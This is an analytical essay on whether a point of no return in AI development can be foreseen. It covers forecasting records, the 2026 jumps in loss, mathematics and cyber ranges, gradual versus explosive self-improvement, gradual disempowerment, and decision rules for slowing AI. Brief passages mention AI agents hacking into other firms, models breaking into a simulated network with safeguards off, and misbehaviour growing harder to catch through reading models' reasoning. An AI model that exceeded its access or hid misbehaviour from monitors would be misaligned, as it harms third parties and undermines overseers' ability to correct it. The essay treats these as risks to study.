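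Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the next round of predictions was somewhat too high on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). On a benchmark that asks models to fix real software bugs, survey respondents expected a top score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81. The same respondents guessed AI companies' combined revenue at about half its true level.

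*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained similar mistakes. It described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, later raised to about 75 per cent. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent on the bug-fixing test by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 per cent. However, they slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when it was roughly $20 billion.

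The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. Early press coverage was about delay, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* the project complained of errors in articles with headlines such as "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Then, in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the estimates of when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030 respectively.

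In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a harder milestone, AI that can replace the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They revised mainly because of a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

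If the new estimate is right, that is a clear miss on pace. It is weaker evidence about the date, because the revised date is itself a forecast that nobody can check yet. The earlier forecasts were also less definite than their medians suggest. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland gave a range for the automated coder of June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. A 43-year range is difficult to disprove or plan around.

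Broader surveys have a more basic problem, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Some gap makes sense because companies take time to adopt machines, but 69 years is a very long time to keep paying people for work that machines do better. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

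### The surprises of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, contains OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked out how fast the loss had been falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. An ordinary scaling law predicts a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the one before.

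The date of the break and the new rate were surprising, though the direction was not. Outsiders also learned of the break about nine months late, because OpenAI had not published the figures. It isn't yet clear whether the rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the fall should slow once the company has caught up. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern and doubts it, but grants that the test dataset was small.

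Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI capability stayed on trend despite the sharp drop in loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers. Loss can therefore fall sharply while measured capability stays on trend, and the case of GPT-4o and o3 shows that capability can also jump without a change in loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

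Mathematics surprised people more. In August, METR's *Q* (2026), a review of whether discovery was speeding up, said only that mathematics had probably accelerated and was hard to measure. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, using an average of three hours of ordinary computing time on each.

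One result limited where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought this result was "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, was "stunned" to recognise one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

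djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AIs had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. The previous record was four in a year. Here too people had the direction right, since AI had been getting better at mathematics for years. They missed the date, if the Olympiad forecasts are any guide, by five or ten years for a much easier feat. And the size was far outside anything in the record, at about sixteen times the best previous annual rate.

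The third surprise came from computer security. In April 2026, a model beat the small, weakly defended practice network of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on 1 December, reports that both of those OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs within a few releases.

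What forecasters missed is harder to identify in this case, because the institute had not published a date by which it expected a model to break into its hardest network. It clearly expected models to improve, since it built harder networks. The size of the change looks much like that in the thirty-step column of the table. Breaking into a company takes a long chain of steps, and if each one becomes a little more reliable, the whole attack can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. A forecaster who knew about this effect could have expected a sudden rise at some point. To predict when, they would have needed to know how reliably a model that OpenAI had not yet trained would complete each step.

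### Jumps in earlier technologies

People who doubt that AI will advance suddenly often point out that technology usually improves step by step. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts tested this by looking for sudden jumps in dozens of historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found ten events that each produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure, and 53 with smaller or less certain jumps. The ten included the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons.

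So large jumps do happen, but we can't use the survey to estimate the odds of one in AI. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so we can't infer much about technology in general from the share that did. Old records are patchy, and a missing decade of data can make steady progress look sudden. Whether there was a jump can also depend on the measure. The atomic bomb equaled thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives when measured by energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

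A jump in a measure can also be expected or unimportant. Isambard Kingdom Brunel spent years planning the *Great Eastern*, so people who had seen the drawings expected its size, and it failed as a passenger ship. The physicists who built the atomic bomb expected it to be far more powerful than TNT. The survey counts departures from earlier trends, but to judge the argument for slowing AI development, readers also need to know how often those departures surprised informed people and how much damage followed.

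History can also mislead in the other direction. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The trend was real, but he had no good reason to think it would continue or that coal could represent technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future depend largely on similar assumptions about how technology develops, and that knowing how AI works doesn't settle whether those assumptions are right. This is a fair point about the long run, but it applies less well to forecasts for next year's models, which events can soon prove wrong.

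### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to judge foreseeability by benchmarks alone, because they conveniently produce a number and a date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which means scores get so close to the maximum that they level off even while models keep improving. The 2025 forecasts show another weakness of relying on benchmarks. The forecasters who overestimated scores on the bug-fixing test also underestimated revenue, which was about twice what they expected. A reader who checked only the test would have wrongly concluded that AI was behind schedule.

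A trend line can also look more reliable than it is because someone has redrawn it to fit later data. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update based on more recent models found a doubling time of about three and a half months. Both lines look smooth on a chart, but after two years AI could complete tasks about 11 times as long at the first rate and about 116 times as long at the second. METR's original report did mention a possible speed-up, but based it on only six data points. To check a forecast fairly, a reader has to use the original line and any doubts the forecasters attached to it.

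Forecasters who are off by five years have still done far better than chance, and some of their errors have a known cause, such as all-or-nothing tasks. The missed forecasts of 2026 therefore don't prove that AI progress is unpredictable, as some readers conclude. They do strengthen the case for starting precautions early, but they don't show that the threshold will arrive suddenly.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what AI systems can do. Predictions about AI's effects on society are rarer and harder to grade, though revenue forecasts provide some evidence. There is no track record for predicting the point of no return, because no forecast of one has reached its target date yet.

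## Check whether gradual change would remove the danger

If AI develops gradually, people might not need to foresee the threshold. A driver in thick fog can't see the next bend, but at walking pace she can stop when she reaches it. **Gradualism** is the view that AI's abilities and effects will grow in steps small enough for society to observe and correct. If gradualism is right, it matters much less that forecasters have misjudged when changes would come and how large they would be, and deliberately slowing down would add little.

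Gradualists predict that AI will advance in small steps and that people will manage to correct what goes wrong. Someone can accept the first prediction and still doubt the second.

### Why the steps might be small

The best-known gradualists are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They also don't claim to foresee AI's effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

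Their main argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, which is slow because people have to change how they work. Many factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s gained little at first because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. In a newer example, from an article published by O'Reilly, Altman admitted in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users, had been using OpenAI's more capable reasoning models on a given day.

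In the same article, Narayanan says that even recursive self-improvement would follow this pattern. He has since become more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk at a leading machine-learning conference, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of a possible cause. He still thinks that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

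Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that society will change overnight, but a much weaker reason to doubt a jump in capability, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves. Some dangers also don't depend on diffusion. Last summer, OpenAI agents hacked into other firms without those firms having to adopt them first.

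Thorstad, the critic of arguments about power-seeking, maintains in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find in the laboratory as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Extra computing power also brings smaller gains than people might expect. In chess, for example, programmers have needed exponentially more of it to improve playing strength at a roughly steady rate.

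This is strong evidence that returns diminish, but chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. AI companies may be able to add them far faster than chip companies could, since their product can do some of the research.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI already helps to build AI. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that friction will cancel much of the gain, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and training that improves one can damage another. Each added agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think up 300 worthwhile tasks a day. However good the agents get, people will still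 argue over who gets to use billions of dollars' worth of computers. Lambert still expects AI to destabilise society within a few years, even without explosive progress.

Even a "gradual" takeoff could be fast. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. Christiano reasoned that AI a little short of superintelligence would already be speeding everything up, and one section of his essay is called "Slower takeoff means faster progress". This takeoff is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky described, in which the decisive change might take days or weeks.

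Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, doesn't find gradual progress reassuring. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Each improvement in AI makes research faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but also leaves harder problems for the next round, as in Thorstad's diminishing returns. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

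Suppose progress comes in rounds, where each round produces an AI that multiplies the speed of research by *a*, and the next round takes *b* times as much work as the last. Each round therefore lasts *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, because the rounds get shorter, and fades if *b* is greater.

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and every round doubles the speed of research, so *a* is 2. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second round takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 12 × 2.5/2 = 15 months.

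| Round | Accelerating (*b* = 1.5) | Fading (*b* = 2.5) | Accelerating, with a limit of 5 times the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 18.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 23.4 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| Total | 36.6 | 98.5 | 48.0 |

When progress accelerates, eight rounds take about three and a half years and make research 256 times as fast. In theory, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years, but the company would run short of computers, electricity or something else first. When progress fades, AI still improves. After five rounds research is 32 times as fast, but the sixth round needs about 98 times as much work as the first.

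The last column adds Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Lambert also uses. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into a small version of this, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. With the fivefold limit, the first three rounds are exactly the same as in the explosive case, and after that they start to lengthen. Someone who watched research accelerate for more than two years couldn't tell from the speed alone which of the two processes they were in.

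The real *a* and *b* also change over time. For example, a new idea can make the next few improvements easier, as reasoning models seem to have done. Nobody has measured either number well enough to predict the next round.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Companies can most easily collect measures of activity. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that this increase in code means researchers get more than twice as much done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

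*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for a day without producing any results. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

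METR tried to measure the speed of the whole process by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

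The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

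For the loop to keep accelerating, AI probably has to come up with new methods as well as carry out people's plans. As of May, Anthropic still saw large gaps in its models' judgement when they chose their own goals, in both engineering and research.

AI does far better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another Anthropic experiment, a team of agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result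 did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested judgement by asking models to suggest the next step at moments when a researcher had gone off course. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. When the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. This fits Lambert's point that AI is best at narrow improvements. Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so the loop could advance far without brilliant ideas.

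Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help AI must be giving if METR's estimate is right. A model's capability depends on computing power and methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times faster than before to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of progress in methods takes nine times the labour, because √9 = 3. Cotra therefore starts with four to nine times the labour, but suggests that about ten times is needed now because researchers have used up the easier ideas.

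Cotra's calculation partly supports both sides. If AI already helps as much as making the research staff ten times faster would, self-improvement is well under way. But that tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the rate of progress, and AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new rate. Cotra thinks it might keep growing, and she points out that simply extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

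Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This won't reassure anyone who fears an explosion, but it doesn't prove that one will happen, because the limit in the table is also invisible until research gets close to it.

Informed people still disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion, though less than they used to. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the chance of one before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people who work at leading AI companies. Company staff see more of the evidence, but they have more reason to believe in their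 own product. The interviews also took place in 2025, before most of this evidence existed. A gradualist who accepts Erdil's figure is still relying on a prediction about pace that has a one in five chance of failing within about two years.

### How smooth change can pass a point of no return

Even if the steps turn out to be small, they may not be safe. Suppose a woman who can paddle at four miles an hour is canoeing on a river above a waterfall. The current is slow where she starts but gets slightly faster every hundred yards. Once it is faster than four miles an hour, she can't paddle back. The water there looks just like the water a few yards before it, and she may not be able to see the waterfall yet.

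Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could carry society past a point like this without a sudden jump in capability or any AI plotting to seize power. They say economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they have depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and beliefs survive only if people pass them on. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the people in charge of institutions will have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

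For example, if workers produce 90 per cent of a country's output, a general strike stops almost everything, and the government has to negotiate. If AI then takes over two percentage points of output a year, no single year looks dramatic, but after forty years workers produce only 10 per cent, and the government can wait for the strikers to give up. One of those years would have been the last in which a strike could work, and nobody would have had any particular reason to notice it.

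Losing one kind of influence can also make it easier to lose another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend some of the savings on lobbying for more automation. A government that gets most of its money from taxing those companies has less to fear from citizens who object. Governments funded mainly by oil are a rough precedent, since many of them need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its oil wealth, which suggests that a lot depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

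*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a way things could go wrong but does not show how likely it is. People would still have votes and property for much of the process, and they might use them. AI systems that did what their users wanted could even help ordinary people spot a threat to their interests and organise against it. The paper does show, however, that people would not necessarily stay in control just because AI changed society slowly.

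### What has to be true for small steps to be safe

Gradualists could supply that premise by arguing that small steps give people time to correct mistakes. The canoeist can watch the bank, notice that she is speeding up and turn round early. This works only if people can see the harm, attribute it to the right cause and undo it in time.

All of that happened with the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers soon traced it to chlorine from CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to cut CFC production. The layer is now recovering, although scientists expect the hole to keep returning until the 2060s.

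AI may be harder to correct, partly because its effects are harder to see. Anthropic defined in advance what would count as dramatic acceleration due to AI: overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company recently said that it "may imminently meet" this standard, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts with inside access can't agree whether AI has crossed a predefined line, people could easily miss a point of no return that nobody has defined.

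AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Kahn reports Pachocki's view that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic says that if AIs come to build their own successors, small faults could compound from one model to the next, and people might lack the tools to detect this.

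Finding the cause can be difficult even when everyone sees the effect. With 11 weeks of access to one company, METR could only tentatively estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Voters would find this much harder. If graduates can't find work, for example, people might blame interest rates, immigration or the government, and try to fix the wrong thing.

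Whether people can undo a harm *in time* depends on how fast AI advances compared with how fast they can correct it. Suppose people discover a problem at the end of the second round in the table, and a legislature takes 18 months to act. In the fading case, AI has not finished another round by then. In the accelerating case, it has finished three more, so the law is aimed at systems that are several generations old. The canoeist has the same problem if she needs ten minutes to turn round and the current will be too strong in five.

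Reversal can also become harder while people wait, as in the example of the power grid whose retired engineers were never replaced. Christiano worries about a much shorter timescale. He thinks slowing down would require painful sacrifices once an intelligence explosion had begun, and that AI companies' governance is probably not mature enough to notice trouble and respond properly.

Slowing AI development would mainly give institutions more time to respond to each new generation of systems. It wouldn't by itself reveal a hidden harm or identify its cause. Gradualists who rely on correcting problems therefore have reason to want outside access to AI companies' data, and to keep people trained in work that AI has taken over, even if they see no need to slow down.

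## Choose a decision rule for when probabilities cannot be trusted

Forecasters have a poor record on the timing and size of changes in AI, and people may not be able to correct mistakes in time. A government still has to decide whether to slow AI development, and development continues if it delays the decision. There are several rules for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities, but they can give opposite answers from the same facts, so it helps to try them all on one example.

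### One choice and three possible states

Suppose a government can leave AI development at full speed or slow it down, and the world is in one of three states. In state A, there is no dangerous threshold, so slowing only delays the benefits. In state B, there is one, and extra time helps people avoid it. In state C, slowing lets a less careful developer take the lead. The scores below are made up and range from 0 (a disaster) to 100 (the best outcome).

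| | A: no dangerous threshold | B: extra time helps to avoid a threshold | C: slowing hands the lead to a less careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Slow down | 90 | 70 | 20 |

Slowing costs 10 points in state A, gains 70 in B and costs 60 in C. Nobody knows which state is the real one.

### Expected value

The standard rule is to choose the act with the higher **expected value**, which is the sum of its scores after each is multiplied by its probability. Suppose C has a probability of 10 per cent. If B also has 10 per cent, A has the remaining 80, and full speed is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 80 = 88, while slowing is worth 81. If B rises to 30 per cent, full speed falls to 68 and slowing only to 77. The two are equal when B is at 18.75 per cent, and above that slowing is worth more.

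The break-even probability of B depends on *c*, the probability of C. Slowing is the better choice when the probability of B is more than (1 + 5*c*)/8, which is 12.5 per cent if C is impossible and 31.25 per cent if C has a probability of 30 per cent. So two people who agree about the danger of the threshold can still disagree about slowing, because one of them worries more about careless rivals.

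This rule has the advantage of using everything people know, including weak evidence. The philosopher John Broome recommends it even for climate policy, where he admits that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities. He tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values", as quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022). Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the best policy on one guess can be terrible on another that the evidence equally allows. Suppose officials guess that B has a probability of 15 per cent. Full speed then wins narrowly, by 83 to 80. But if they should have guessed 40 per cent, they have chosen a policy worth 58 over one worth 75.

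Someone with no idea of the probabilities might treat the three states as equally likely. Both acts then score 60. But suppose an analyst splits B into "a threshold this decade" and "a threshold next decade", with the same scores in each, and treats all four states as equally likely. Slowing then scores 62.5 and full speed scores 45. If the analyst splits C in two instead, full speed scores 65 and slowing scores 50. The ranking changes only because the analyst divided the states differently. Alexander's list of things the aliens might want had the same problem.

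### Using a range of probabilities

Officials who can't defend one number might still be able to defend a range. Suppose they keep C at 10 per cent and put B between 5 and 40 per cent.

| Probability of B | Full speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 82 |
| 18.75% | 79.25 | 79.25 |
| 40% | 58 | 75 |

A demanding rule is to choose an act only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Neither slowing down nor continuing at full speed does, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. In practice that favours full speed, because development continues while officials wait for an answer. A more permissive rule allows any act that has the higher expected value at some probability in the range. Both acts meet that condition, so this rule doesn't settle the choice either.

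Another rule judges each act by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range. It favours slowing, by 75 to 58. This rule suits people who want protection against having guessed too low, and it doesn't require them to pretend they know more than they do. But in this example both acts do worse as B becomes more likely, so the result depends on where the top of the range is set. If the range stopped at 15 per cent, full speed would win by 83 to 80. The result also depends on keeping C at 10 per cent. If C could be as likely as 50 per cent, full speed would win by 50 to 47.

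A compromise rule gives some weight to the lowest expected value and the rest to the highest. Here it favours slowing if the lowest gets more than about 39 per cent of the weight, but officials can't work out what weight to use from the evidence about AI. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both of these rules give too much power to the extremes. They compare the probabilities in a range to members of a committee, where a policy that all the moderate members rate highly might still lose because of one pessimist.

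### Rules that ignore probability

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. **Maximin** selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome has a value of 0 at full speed and 20 with slowing, so maximin favours slowing.

**Minimax regret** is based on how far each act could fall short of the best possible result. In state B, for example, slowing scores 70 and full speed scores 0, so full speed has a regret of 70.

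| Regret | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Slow down | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The rule picks the act with the smaller largest regret, which is again slowing.

Suppose somebody argues that a less careful developer would be worse than anyone had assumed, and changes the 20 in the first table to −10. The worst outcome of slowing is now below 0 and its largest regret is 90, so both rules switch to full speed. The expected value of slowing falls by only 3 points, because the 30-point loss has a probability of 10 per cent. The break-even probability of B rises from 18.75 to 22.5 per cent.

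Rules that ignore probability therefore depend heavily on which outcomes people list. Anyone can change the verdict by adding a bad enough outcome, however unlikely, without learning anything about AI. An opponent of slowing could add a plague that only faster AI progress would have cured in time, and score slowing at −50 in that case. A supporter could answer with a case in which full speed leads to −100, and the exchange could continue indefinitely.

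Minimax regret also depends on which *acts* people list. The original table could also include a crash programme to speed AI up, which scores 90 in A, −20 in B and 100 in C. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible score in C to 100, which increases the regret of slowing there from 60 to 80. Full speed still has a largest regret of 70, so it now ranks above slowing, although the only change was to add an option that the rule rejects.

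The two rules can also disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12. The worst result of treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17, so maximin rules out treatment. But the largest regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from leaving it alone, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks real precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people would give up.

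Maximin has a practical advantage because people only need to rank the outcomes, while regret and expected value require them to say how much better one outcome is than another. But maximin can be absurdly cautious when the worst cases are close. If one act scores 7 or 6 and another scores 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the 15 is almost certain.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for reasoning from the worst case. People may do it because they can't assign sharp probabilities, or because they care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Only the first motive is a response to an unforeseeable threshold. Someone with the second might want to slow AI down even if forecasters could give the exact chance of disaster, so their case depends little on whether the threshold can be foreseen.

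### The precautionary principle

In public debate, worst-case reasoning usually appears as the precautionary principle, which has many versions. A mild one, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government following it could not refuse to slow AI merely because the danger is unproven. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so AI companies would have to show that continuing was safe.

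Historical cases support the principle. Governments ignored early warnings about asbestos, for instance, because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time researchers had proof, it was too late for many people. But critics say that mild versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent.

Gardiner (2004), who writes on the ethics of climate change, defends a narrow version that limits maximin to cases meeting three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: people lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes if they don't take precautions. In later work Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster finds that everyone who writes on the principle seems to accept this condition. It would exclude most of the invented plagues and catastrophes that make plain maximin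 so easy to manipulate.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. Stabilising emissions might cost about 2 per cent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who says that if Americans were on course to double their incomes by 2060, this cost would delay the doubling only until 2062.

AI fits these conditions well if the table contains only states A and B. Slowing then guarantees at least 70 and gives up at most 10, while full speed risks a disaster. AI fits less well once state C is included, because slowing could then end at 20, or at −10, and people would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon will also disagree that the gains matter little.

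In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. The table supports his objection. With only A and B, maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities all favour slowing, so nobody needs a special principle. Once C is back, the rules can favour different options, and the easy case doesn't show which rule to follow.

#### Does precaution forbid everything?

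In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known attack on the strong versions, which he says lead "in no direction at all". He argues that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. In the table, full speed might end in disaster in state B, and slowing might lead to something nearly as bad in state C. A government that had to avoid both risks could not act at all.

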